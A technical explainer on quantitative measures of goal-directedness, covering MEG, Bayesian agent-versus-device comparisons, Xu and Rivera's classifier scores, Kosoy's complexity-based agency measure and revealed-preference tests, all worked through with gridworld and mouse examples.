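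The observer doesn't know the correct Q-values, but she can check how closely her estimates satisfy the recursion that defines them. The errors accumulate from the last step to the first. If each step violates the recursion by at most η, again after multiplying by β, the score can be too high by up to *n*(*n* + 1)η. For 40 moves this is 1,640η, so even a violation of 0.001 allows an error of 1.6. This is the worst case, since errors often partly cancel. To guarantee the bound, she must also check every state that the model might reach, which is impossible in a world too large to plan in exactly.

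Sampling errors tend to make the score too high even when the estimate of the partition function is correct on average. In the three-square world with β = log 2, the four routes have a total weight of 7. Suppose the observer picks one route at random and multiplies its weight by four to estimate the total. She gets 16 if she picks the route to the cheese and 4 if she picks any other. These estimates average 7, the correct total. But to calculate the probability of the route taken by the mouse that always moves right, she divides that route's weight, 4, by her estimate. Three times out of four, her estimate is 4, so she calculates a probability of 1 and gives the mouse 1.39, the highest possible score. Otherwise she gives it 0. Her average score is 1.04, compared with a true value of 0.83 at this β.

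The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. The observer subtracts this logarithm, so the estimated accuracy is too high on average. More samples reduce the bias, which is largest when high-utility routes are rare, as they are in any hard task.

An observer can still use approximate methods to search for the utility function, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how she found it. She can search with sampling, adversarial training or unfinished plans, then fix the utility function and β and run exact soft value iteration once. The score from that last run is a lower bound if she knows the policy and the dynamics. This replaces 1,000 rounds of exact planning with one. In the 50-feature world with sparse transitions, a single backward pass would take about four days at a trillion multiplications per second, instead of more than a decade, though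 the memory problem would remain.

### Larger systems

MacDermott and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and concede that computing MEG may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. CliffWorld, which has 40 states, appears to be the largest environment with a published MEG score as of October 2026. Later papers have cited MEG more than they have computed it. Arghal and colleagues discuss it as earlier work in their study of language model agents, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on it to argue that goal-directedness can be a quantity and not just an informal idea.

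Because the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute, Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, see reason to look for methods that need less computation, such as training a classifier on examples of behaviour. The harder part of scaling up MEG is showing that the final model policy is close enough to soft-optimal for its predictive accuracy to count as evidence of a goal. The search for a utility function is less of an obstacle, since IRL researchers have fitted reward functions in much larger worlds than CliffWorld.

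## How can an observer tell an agent from a mere device?

Because MEG compares a goal's predictions only with guessing, it can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one with a reflex such as "turn towards the stronger smell". Orseau and colleagues compare the two explanations with each other. They call a system a *device* when the observer describes it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* when she describes it by a function that it optimises. Their method gives the probability that the system is an agent, given its recorded trajectory.

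### Two families of explanations

The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal to try, so she tries many of each. She gives every candidate rule a prior weight, works out how probable the recorded actions are under that rule, and takes the weighted average. This average, $M_d$, is the likelihood of the trajectory if the system is a device. A similar average over goals gives $M_g$, the likelihood if it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues start with a probability of one half for each family, so Bayes' rule gives

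$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{trajectory}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

An agent in this method takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε. The observer doesn't have to estimate ε. She gives every value from 0 to 1 equal weight and averages over them, which leads to an exact formula for each goal *u*:

$$\pi_u = \left(\prod_{\text{best}} \frac{1}{b_t}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{not best}} \frac{1}{A - b_t}\right) \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T_u^+}^{-1}$$

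Here *A* is the number of available actions, $b_t$ is how many of them are best at step *t*, *T* is the number of steps, and $T_u^+$ is the number of steps on which the system took a best action. One product runs over those steps and the other over the rest. The last two factors make every number of successes from 0 to *T* equally probable in advance, and every order equally probable for a given number of successes. $M_g$ is the weighted average of $\pi_u$ over the goals.

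A device in their experiments reacts to a *context*, which consists of what is in front of it and its own last action. For each context, the observer gives equal weight to every possible set of probabilities for the *A* actions. Averaging over them gives the multinomial likelihood

$$M_d = \prod_c \frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c + A - 1)!}$$

where $T_c$ counts the visits to context *c* and $T_{c,i}$ counts how often the system took action *i* there. This is the same as predicting each action with probability (times taken here before + 1)/(visits so far + *A*), so the device model starts from guessing and learns the system's habits.

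### Five steps, worked through

Suppose a system has four actions and might be pursuing any of four goals, each with a weight of ¼. It takes five steps, and every step is the single best action for the same goal. The formula gives 1/6 for that goal, so the agent likelihood is at least ¼ × 1/6 = 1/24.

If the five steps fall in five different contexts, the device model has no habits to draw on. It predicts each action with probability ¼, for a likelihood of 1/1024. The probability of an agent is then

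$$\frac{1/24}{1/24 + 1/1024} \approx 0.98$$

If instead the system repeats one action in one context, the device model learns quickly. It assigns that action successive probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8, which multiply to 1/56, and the probability of an agent falls to about 0.70. These illustrative figures are calculated from the formulas and ignore the other three goals. If those goals required different actions throughout, including them would raise the agent likelihood by only about 1%.

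Even a 0.70 probability of an agent seems high for a system that has done the same thing five times. After twenty repetitions it would be 0.95, because the device model has an unknown frequency for each of four actions, whereas the agent model has only one unknown error rate. A fairer comparison would use a device model that follows a fixed rule with a single error rate. There are four such rules for one context, just as there are four goals, so the probability of an agent would stay at one half however many times the system repeated the action.

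### The mouse and the thermostat

This fairer comparison also explains why the thermostat is a borderline case. A thermostat has two contexts, cold and warm, and two actions, heating and not heating, so it could follow any of four fixed rules. If it is an agent, it could have either of two goals, keeping the temperature near the setting or keeping it away from the setting. If it always heats when cold and never when warm, the odds settle at two to one in favour of an agent, and further readings would not change them. This is because the behaviour fits one of the two possible goals but only one of the four possible rules.

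A mouse always walks to the cheese, whether it is on the left or the right. After 20 successes, the evidence favours the cheese goal over coin flipping by more than a million to one, but over the family of reflexes by only two to one. Observing the mouse in more varied situations would help separate it from a reflex. With ten situations and two actions in each, there are 1,024 possible fixed rules, while one goal covers all ten situations. The odds in favour of an agent then approach 512 to one as the mouse repeatedly reaches the cheese in each situation. This quantifies Bennett's argument that attributing a goal is justified when it unifies many responses to many inputs.

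Writers have long disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes one camp that counts thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents and another that grants only that they behave in some ways as if they were. *Discovering Agents* instead tests whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. An existing thermostat isn't an agent by this test, because it wouldn't adapt if someone changed the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change.

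The observer can include this intervention in the Bayesian comparison. Suppose she has 20 correct readings, swaps the heater for a cooler and takes ten more. The thermostat still switches on when the room is cold, as the fixed rule predicts, but this now makes the room colder. If she updates the agent model to reflect the cooler's effect on the room, ten wrong moves out of thirty shift the odds to about 15 million to one in favour of a device.

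### What happened in the gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a small walled grid with four coloured balloons. The four balloons were the possible goals, weighted equally. A device could perceive only the cell in front of it, which could be empty, a wall or one of the balloons. Combined with the last action, this gives 24 contexts. The experimenters chose each path the triangle took, then calculated how likely that path was for an agent and for a device. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

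| Trajectory | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changes its goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

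The system took 66 steps on the poor route when 36 would have been enough, so it would have looked mediocre if judged on performance alone. Yet the odds still favour an agent by nearly 100,000 to one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours.

The list of goals did not include avoiding walls, which people are tempted to attribute to the wall-follower, so the experiment doesn't test that goal directly. It would probably have predicted the wall-follower's moves badly anyway, since several moves usually avoid the wall equally well. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicts the actual move.

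Bayes' rule divides all the probability between the two families, even when both explain the behaviour poorly, as they do for the random trajectory. The method reports a 92% probability of a device, but guessing each of the four actions with probability ¼ would have a negative log-likelihood of 138.6, which is better than either family's. If the observer included guessing as a third hypothesis with equal prior weight, guessing would get about 95% of the probability. She should therefore look at the likelihoods as well, because a probability of 0.08 for an agent doesn't mean that she has found a good mechanical rule.

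These demonstrations use a handful of hand-made paths, with no independent measure of which ones were goal-directed. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing the results with human judgements.

### Agents that change their minds

In the goal-changing trajectory, the triangle heads towards one balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. Pursuit of a single balloon doesn't explain this path, so the agent family with one fixed goal fits it much worse than the device family does, with a negative log-likelihood of 92.14 compared with 64.49.

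People change goals midway too, as the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum pointed out in 2009. Orseau and colleagues allow for this with a *switching prior*. At step *t* the agent keeps its goal with probability *t*/(*t* + 1), and otherwise draws a goal afresh. With four goals, a change at step 20 multiplies the likelihood by about 1/84, which adds 4.4 to the negative log-likelihood. In this trajectory, allowing changes lowers the total by 62. If an agent never changes its goal, allowing changes adds at most log(*t* + 1).

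Because each goal switch carries a penalty, the agent family would soon lose its advantage if a system appeared to change its goal at every step. Unknown-utility MEG has no such penalty, so an observer who lets the values of squares vary from step to step can attribute a new goal to the system at every step.

The exact formula for averaging over ε doesn't combine well with switching, so Orseau and colleagues used 50 evenly spaced values of ε instead. Excluding planning, this makes the calculation take about 50 times as long, but the added time is trivial for four goals.

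### Letting any program count

Four balloons and 24 contexts are convenient choices. Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version, in which a device can be any computer program that predicts actions from the history so far. Each program gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, which is a form of the *Solomonoff prior*. The observer can weight utility functions in the same way, so a goal that takes 30 bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 20.

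If some program of length $\ell$ describes the system correctly, the whole family predicts almost as well as that program, even though the observer doesn't know which program it is. The family's total negative log-likelihood is at most $\ell$ bits higher, however long the trajectory.

Unfortunately, the universal family of devices includes agents in disguise. One short program, an *interpreter*, could contain the rules of the maze and a planning procedure. Given any utility function, it works out the best moves and makes them. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, every agent whose goal takes $\ell$ bits is also a device of at most about $\ell + c$ bits. It follows that

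$$M_d \ge 2^{-c} M_g, \qquad P(\text{agent} \mid \text{trajectory}) \le \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-c}}$$

With a ten-bit interpreter, the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed 1,024 to one, even if the mouse found its way through a thousand mazes. A more realistic interpreter of several hundred bits would allow much higher odds, but they would still have a limit.

The length of the interpreter, *c*, depends on the programming language. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) states the standard result that changing the reference machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant. This constant matters little when the strings are long. But a constant number of bits is a constant factor in the odds, and the odds here are limited, so that factor can matter. In a language with a built-in planning command, *c* could be tiny,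 and the agent hypothesis could never become much more probable than the device hypothesis.

A device can also be redescribed as an agent, since the utility functions in this framework may depend on the system's own actions. For any deterministic device, Armstrong and Mindermann construct a reward under which an agent acts identically. The reward is longer than the device's program by only a constant, and averaging over ε lowers the probability of the behaviour by at most a further factor of *T* + 1. So with the Solomonoff prior, the agent family can't assign the behaviour a much lower probability than the device family does. The gridworld results are clear because of the restrictions on what a device can perceive and what an agent can want.

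### Charging for computing time

The interpreter is a short program, but it can take a long time to plan. The *speed prior* gives less weight to programs that take longer to produce their output. Orseau and colleagues propose it as a computable alternative to the Solomonoff prior. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes a closely related measure, Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

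Suppose the interpreter plans by listing every route. With four actions and 20 moves there are about a trillion routes, which adds 40 bits under Levin's measure. With 200 moves it adds 400 bits. The number of bits needed to disguise an agent as a device therefore no longer has a fixed limit, though it stays low in a maze that allows efficient planning.

This creates the opposite problem. If every device has an equivalent agent, everything may start to look like an agent, because the agent family's planning still isn't counted in the description length. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on goals, from $2^{-\ell(u)}$ to $2^{-2\ell(u)}$. For example, a reflex table for a maze of a thousand squares, with two bits for the action in each, takes about 2,000 bits as a device, plus a little for looking up entries. Described as an agent with a goal tailored to produce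 the same actions, it now incurs a penalty of about 4,000 bits. A simple goal, such as reaching the cheese, might take 20 bits and incur a penalty of 40.

Doubling is only their example of a correction. The theory gives no reason to prefer a factor of two, and an observer who uses another factor may get another answer. Their experiments used neither prior. MacDermott and colleagues describe the method as using a Solomonoff prior over utility functions, which is true of the general proposal but not of the experiments.

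The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy also compares the complexity of a goal with that of behaviour, but her definition gives a score instead of a probability. As Xu and Rivera present it, the observer looks for a goal and a model of the world that are together much simpler than any policy that does as well as the system. The score is the difference in bits between the simplest such policy and the goal and model. The interpreter limits this score too, because wherever a program can compute optimal plans, some policy that does as well as the system is at most *c* bits longer than the goal and model. Xu and Rivera note that the score is infinite for AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, but no program can compute AIXI's behaviour.

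### How the comparison with MEG comes out

MEG uses the goal and β that fit best, whereas the Bayesian method averages over goals and error rates. The difference matters most for short records. A mouse that flips a coin always gets the maximum MEG estimate after one trial, but its Bayesian probability of being an agent stays at one half, because both families assign the move that same probability.

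Averaging also penalises long lists of goals. If the observer in the five-step example considers 400 equally weighted goals instead of four, and the additional ones predict nothing useful, the probability that the system is an agent falls from 0.98 to 0.30. Unknown-utility MEG, by contrast, can't fall when she adds goals. The Bayesian penalty doesn't grow with the number of steps, though, so ten steps in ten different contexts would bring the probability back above 0.99.

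The ε-greedy model handles errors more crudely than MEG because it treats disastrous and harmless mistakes as equally likely. With more than two actions, it also can't represent a mouse that seeks the worst outcome, because a high ε only spreads the mouse's moves evenly over everything but the best. To cover that case, the observer has to add the opposite goal to her list, whereas MEG uses a negative β. But the ε-greedy model depends only on which actions are best, so the units of utility don't matter and she doesn't have to search for β.

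That saves a good deal of computing when there are few goals. The observer solves one planning problem per goal, four in the gridworld, and can reuse each solution for every value of ε, whereas MEG requires a new plan for each value of β tested. But if the goal could be reaching any set of squares in a 40-square world, there would be about a trillion planning problems. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that MEG may scale better because its gradient search works on continuous classes of utility functions.

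The Bayesian method has the more informative baseline, because a reflex is a much stronger alternative explanation to a goal than coin flipping is. However, it requires the observer to choose a family of devices as well as a class of goals, and even the way she averages over a device's habits can change the answer, from 0.50 to 0.70 in the five-step example.

### What later researchers did with it

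As of October 2026, the method appears to have no published test beyond small gridworlds, a limitation that Xu and Rivera pointed out in 2024. Their own score keeps the Bayesian comparison but replaces the family of devices with policies chosen uniformly at random. They call this a rough approximation and the original definition more elegant. This substitution brings back MEG's difficulty, because the comparison no longer includes a simple reflex.

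*Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) uses a similar calculation to guide planning programs. The program samples many complete trajectories and keeps those that begin the way the observed one did. The weighted share of these that reach the goal is the probability that the observed system is heading there. If the weights are equal and 50 of 200 matching samples reach the goal, the probability is one quarter. The comparison set reflects an observer's presumption that unknown trajectories have no goal. It therefore represents the devices, although it contains no explicit rules.

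*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines a system's internal states rather than comparing predictions. The observer looks for a way to read each state as a set of beliefs about the hidden parts of the world, then checks whether the system updates those beliefs correctly and acts optimally on them. This requires access to the system's internals. It shows whether interpreting the system as an agent is consistent, but not whether that interpretation predicts better than a mechanical one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished even in principle.

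## Can behaviour be scored against many goals at once?

When the goal is unknown, MEG searches for the utility function that best predicts the mouse's moves, but the search may stop before finding it. An observer can avoid this search by comparing the behaviour with many goals. Xu and Rivera draw goals at random and consider how often each policy is best. Vanessa Kosoy's measure of agency covers every goal that a computer program can express, but penalises longer programs. Economists have a much older test that shows in one calculation whether any sensible utility function could explain a series of purchases.

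### Policies that are best for many goals

Some policies are optimal for many reward functions and others for hardly any. Xu and Rivera turn this difference into a score. They describe three ways to draw a policy at random in a given environment:

- *Uniform policy sampling* gives the same probability to every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state.
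- *Uniform reward sampling* gives each state or transition a random reward, for instance between −1 and 1, and then takes a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
- *Uniform sparsity sampling* does the same, but puts rewards on only a random selection of states or transitions and leaves the rest at or near zero.

The score compares the probability of the system's policy under two of these schemes, for example

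$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{uniform reward sampling})}{P(\pi \mid \text{uniform policy sampling})}$$

A score of 1 means the policy is no more typical of reward maximisers than of random draws. The average score over all policies in an environment is always 1, so some policies can score high only if others score low.

For example, a mouse lives on two squares, A and B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other square. It has four deterministic policies, each with probability ¼ under uniform policy sampling. Each square has a random reward, which the mouse collects for every step it spends there. If A has the higher reward, the best policy is to stay on A and move from B. If B does, the best policy is to stay on B and move from A. Each case occurs half the time, so each of these policies scores ½ ÷ ¼ = 2. The other two policies, always staying and always moving, score 0 because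 they are never best unless the rewards are exactly equal.

These scores depend on how the observer draws the goals and the policies. If she allows for imperfection by giving the policy she draws a 0.1 probability of the wrong action on each square, the two policies that scored 0 rise to 0.36 and the other two drop to 1.64.

The scores change more if rewards are assigned to transitions, as they are in Xu and Rivera's formal definition. The mouse may then value crossing from A to B in itself. If it looks far ahead, constant moving is best whenever the average reward for the two crossings exceeds the reward for staying on either square, which happens in 7 cases out of 24. If it cares only about the next reward, its best action on one square is independent of its best action on the other, so all four policies are equally likely to be best.

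| On A | On B | Rewards on squares | Rewards on squares, 10% wrong actions | Rewards on transitions, looking far ahead | Rewards on transitions, next step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Move | 2 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Move | Stay | 2 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Stay | Stay | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Move | Move | 0 | 0.36 | 1.17 | 1 |

The last column fits Xu and Rivera's argument that short-sighted policies, which pursue goals that never reach beyond the next step and so are fairly harmless, should not score high. When a large immediate reward explains what an agent does in one state, many different policies take that same action, and each gets only a small share of the probability. Xu and Rivera call this argument loose, but it holds exactly in the two-square world, where short-sighted maximisers are indistinguishable from random draws.

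Xu and Rivera use sparse rewards as their version of simplicity. A reward function that gives nonzero reward to only a few transitions is quicker to specify than one that does so for all of them, so it is less likely to be a contrived explanation. Sparse rewards should also favour far-sighted policies. If rewards are everywhere, a mouse can settle for a decent square nearby, but if the only cheese is ten squares away, its first step makes sense only as part of the whole route. In the two-square world, sparsity makes no difference, because a penalty on A has the same effect as a reward on B.

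### From the ratio to a classifier

Counting soon becomes impractical. With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. To find out how often a particular policy is optimal, the observer would have to solve the planning problem for millions of random reward functions. Xu and Rivera avoid this by turning the question round. They imagine flipping a coin, drawing the policy by reward sampling if it lands heads and by policy sampling if it lands tails. Bayes' rule then gives

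$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\text{heads} \mid \pi)}{1 - P(\text{heads} \mid \pi)}$$

In the two-square world, heads produces the policy "stay on A, move from B" half the time, and tails produces it a quarter of the time. The probability that this policy came from heads is therefore 2/3, and the score is the odds, 2 to 1. The observer can estimate this probability by drawing many policies each way and training a classifier to tell them apart. She doesn't need to see any policy twice if the classifier learns features that many optimal policies share.

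The method works less well for extreme scores. Suppose there are ten squares and the mouse can go directly from any square to any other, or stay. It has ten billion policies. The policy of always going to square 7 is best whenever square 7 has the highest reward, which is one time in ten, so its score is a billion. To report that score, a classifier would have to output a probability of 0.999999999, and no ordinary training set could teach it the difference between that and 0.99999. Xu and Rivera suggest splitting the comparison into easier stages:

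$$\frac{P(\pi \mid \text{sparse rewards})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})} = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{sparse rewards})}{P(\pi \mid \text{dense rewards})} \times \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{dense rewards})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}$$

They also propose adding intermediate schemes, such as one that assigns each state a random value and then finds rewards consistent with those values. A separate classifier would estimate each factor.

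### Ten thousand small worlds

To test the idea, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 MDPs with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a deterministic result, and every state had at least one *self-loop*, an action that leaves the agent where it is. They put random rewards on a random number of transitions. They computed the optimal policy for half of the MDPs and generated a random policy for the other half. Then they trained classifiers to tell the optimal policies from the random ones, comparing logistic regression with a small neural network.

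The most predictive feature was whether the policy takes self-loops, followed by the number of states directly reachable from the states it visits, and then the number of steps before it begins to repeat itself. Any fixed policy must eventually repeat itself in a finite world without chance. Using several features together raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network was not significantly better than logistic regression. Policies the classifier rated goal-directed took fewer self-loops and had more states within reach. Xu and Rivera connect this with earlier theoretical work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who found that optimal policies in many MDPs tend to keep options open.

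The self-loops also have a simpler explanation. If each state has exactly one, a random policy takes it in 2.5 of the ten states on average, while an optimal policy takes it only where staying leads to the most reward. A classifier can use this difference without detecting anything like planning. About 6% of random policies contain no self-loops by chance, and a classifier that relied on this feature would score them as highly goal-directed. In the two-square world, it would score constant moving above both policies that can be optimal for rewards on squares.

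A classifier may learn other accidents of how the experimenters made the policies. When rewards are sparse, many actions are often equally good. If the planning program breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered action, that action will appear unusually often in the "optimal" policies, and the classifier can use it to identify them. The formula for G is correct only for the policies that the two procedures produce, and a real system's policy may not resemble either set.

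Two of the further tests went badly. Xu and Rivera could not build an adequate classifier to separate sparse-reward policies from dense-reward ones, the comparison meant to pick out simple goals among policies that already maximise something. They also found the method had more trouble in less structured worlds. When they made the transition probabilities random and solved one world for 10,000 different reward functions, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. They took this to mean that the optimal policies were spread roughly uniformly, which would leave a classifier almost nothing to learn.

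That inference is weaker than it looks, because the sample was too small to distinguish a uniform spread over policies from one that a good classifier could exploit. For example, in a world with ten states and four actions, suppose that only a tenth of the million policies are ever optimal, all equally often, so that each scores 10. In 10,000 draws, the most common policy would still usually appear only three times.

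In larger settings, training replaces exact planning. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense rewards in a taxi-driving game, each for 10,000 rounds, and later extended the comparison to language models. Agents learn more slowly when rewards are rare, so a classifier meant to detect sparse-reward training may instead be detecting unfinished training.

### When the observer has only seen part of the policy

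G scores a complete policy, but an observer rarely knows what the mouse would do in every state. She can still use the same idea by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that fit her recordings. If she has seen the mouse only on A, where it stays, half of the reward-maximising policies and half of the random ones fit, so the ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing. If she then puts the mouse on B and it moves to A, the ratio rises to 2.

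Extended in this way, the score is close to the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices. It shares that method's advantage of averaging over goals, but also its arbitrariness. In the two-square table, moving the rewards from squares to transitions changes the score from 0 to 1.17, and the observer cannot tell from the mouse's behaviour which is right.

### Charging for complicated goals

Instead of drawing goals from a hat, Kosoy's measure considers all of them and penalises each by the length of its description. Her research plan *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) tentatively defines the agency of a policy π as

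$$g(\pi) = \max_{U,\,M} \left( \min_{\pi' \,:\, \mathbb{E}_M[U \mid \pi'] \,\ge\, \mathbb{E}_M[U \mid \pi]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U, M) \right)$$

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. U is a utility function. M is a programming language that represents the agent's beliefs about the world, because each language has its own Solomonoff prior over worlds.

The first term in the brackets is the length of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the system, as measured by U. It is large when no short program can do that well. The second term is the combined length of the goal and the beliefs. A high score therefore means that a short statement of what the system wants and believes accounts for behaviour that no short set of instructions could match. The simplest policy can't be longer than the system's own, so a computable policy never scores much more than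 its own length. Kosoy reads the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

This deals with the made-to-measure utility function, which takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so the difference is about zero. Kosoy argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that an observer can infer preferences from behaviour alone. But her answer still relies on the kind of assumption they said was needed, because the formula gives a system credit only for doing well at a goal. The hypothesis that the mouse hates cheese and always picks its own worst option gets no credit, since almost any policy does at least as well at avoiding cheese.

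### Counting policies instead of measuring programs

A related definition is easier to work through by hand. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel measure how intelligent an agent is relative to a given goal. They choose a baseline, which is a probability distribution over policies, and consider how likely a policy drawn from it is to do at least as well as the agent. An observer who doesn't know the goal can subtract the length of each candidate:

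$$\text{score for } U = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \text{baseline}}\big[\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi'] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]\big] \;-\; K(U)$$

A goal's score rises by one bit for each halving of the share of policies that satisfy it at least as well as the observed policy, and falls by one bit for each bit in the goal's description.

Suppose a mouse passes ten junctions and turns left or right at each, which gives it 1,024 possible policies. Each junction has a crumb of cheese on one side, in no particular pattern, and the mouse gets all ten. The observer knows the maze, so she charges only for the goal. With invented but plausible description lengths, and a baseline that gives all policies equal weight, the candidates compare as follows:

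| Candidate goal | Share of policies that do as well | Bits gained | Length of goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get as many crumbs as possible | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Make exactly these ten turns | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | at least 10 | 0 or less |
| Get the crumb at the first junction | 1 in 2 | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| No preference | all | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the mouse misses two crumbs, 56 of the 1,024 policies do at least as well, so the cheese goal gains only 4.2 bits and scores 0.2. If the mouse gets five crumbs, the average from flipping a coin, the goal gains 0.7 bits and scores −3.3.

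The baseline matters as much as the goals. Kosoy's utility functions may refer to the agent's own actions, so a mouse that turns left at every junction would also score 6 if "turn left" takes four bits. Kosoy and Appel recommend a baseline that favours simple policies. If it gives "always turn left" a probability of 1/16, that goal gains at most four bits and the mouse scores zero. But the baseline will also favour the simple reflex "turn towards the smell". If it gives that reflex a probability of 1/32, the mouse that gets every crumb scores at most 1. Unlike MEG, this measure gives little credit for success that a simple reflex could achieve.

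The numbers in such a small example are sensitive to the programming language used to measure lengths. Changing the language alters Kosoy's agency measure by at most a constant, which she counts as an advantage over Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier measure of machine intelligence, but a constant of ten bits would outweigh every entry in the table. Kosoy also notes that this bound does not fully hold when the observer treats the agent's beliefs as known, as in this example, because changing the language can also change those beliefs. The measure is meant for systems whose policies take thousands or millions of bits to describe.

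### Hard work

The interpreter still limits the score in any maze that a computer can solve. Kosoy expects to replace plain program length with a measure that also counts computation. One version she has considered adds up five terms: the length of the program that builds the policy, the time and memory that program needs, and the time and memory the finished policy needs to act. This separates the computation used to train a system from the computation used to run it. The times enter as logarithms, as in Levin complexity, so that a brute-force search through all strings of *n* bits adds about as much to the total as writing down the answer in *n* bits.

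The game of go shows why this could help. The rules and the instruction "win" fit into a short program, and with unlimited time another short program could play perfectly by trying every possibility. But go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so a search that visited each one once would add about 565 bits for time alone. If no program with a lower total of bits for length and time can match a strong player, the player can score several hundred bits for "win at go", because achieving that goal takes much more work than stating it. The made-to-measure goal still scores zero.

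### Why nobody can compute it in general

No program can calculate K for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order, calculate K for each, and print the first string that takes more than a million bits to describe. That short program would be a description of the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

An uncomputable quantity is often still useful if an observer can bound it from one side, as she does with unknown-utility MEG. This score is harder to bound because it is the difference of two uncomputable quantities. Finding a short program for the goal shows that K(U, M) is small, which helps to establish a high score. But she must also show that no short policy does as well as the system, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Any fixed system of axioms can prove only finitely many statements that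 a particular string has no shorter description. Showing that the score is low is also hard, because finding a short policy that does equally well rules out one candidate goal and leaves infinitely many others.

If she restricts the measure to a small programming language and a maze where she can check every policy, she can compute every term. She can also sample baseline policies to estimate what share of them do as well as the observed one. In the ten-junction maze, a few thousand samples would show that this share is about 1 in 1,000. If the share were 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, ordinary sampling would in practice never find such a policy.

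Kosoy lists several variants of the measure, including one that counts policies under a simplicity prior, and leaves open whether they agree with the original up to a constant. She also hopes to recover a system's goal by taking the utility function that achieves the maximum. She doesn't expect this to give a stable answer for weak agents, since there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. The goal should become better defined as the score increases. Her first precise version of this conjecture was false, but she thinks other versions may be true.

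### Could any utility function explain these purchases?

Economists have long had a similar problem, because they see what people buy at different prices but not what people want. A *revealed-preference* test compares what a buyer chose with what she could have afforded but turned down. If she bought pears when she could have afforded a basket of apples, she must like the pears at least as much.

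Suppose the mouse can press a lever ten times a day to get cheese and seeds. On Monday a crumb of cheese takes 1 press and a seed takes 2. The mouse chooses 2 crumbs and 4 seeds, using 2 + 8 = 10 presses. On Tuesday a crumb takes 2 presses and a seed takes 1, and the mouse chooses 4 crumbs and 2 seeds, using 8 + 2 = 10 presses. On Monday it could have had Tuesday's meal for 4 + 4 = 8 presses, with 2 to spare, so it apparently prefers Monday's meal. On Tuesday it could have had Monday's meal for 8 presses, so it apparently prefers Tuesday's. If more food is always better, no utility function fits both days.

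With many purchases, the contradiction may run through a longer chain, in which A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* forbids any such chain in which at least one of the rejected bundles was strictly cheaper than the one chosen. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits some utility function in which more is better if and only if it contains no forbidden chain. (The axiom's present form came later.) A finite check on the purchases therefore covers all these utility functions at once, so the observer doesn't have to search through them.

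Afriat's theorem also shows how to build the utility function when there is one. For each purchase *i*, with prices $p_i$ and bundle $x_i$, the observer looks for a number $u_i$ and a positive number $\lambda_i$ that satisfy

$$u_j \le u_i + \lambda_i \, p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i) \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of bundle *i*, and $\lambda_i$ is the value of an extra lever press on that day. For the inconsistent mouse, $p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)$ is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions, so each bundle would have to be worth less than the other, which is impossible.

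A mouse that takes 4 crumbs and 3 seeds on Monday, and 3 crumbs and 4 seeds on Tuesday, passes. Each day it buys more of the cheaper food, and the other day's meal would have cost 11 presses. Setting both *u*'s to 0 and both *λ*'s to 1 satisfies the inequalities. They give the utility function

$$U(\text{cheese}, \text{seeds}) = \min(\text{cheese} + 2\,\text{seeds},\; 2\,\text{cheese} + \text{seeds}) - 10$$

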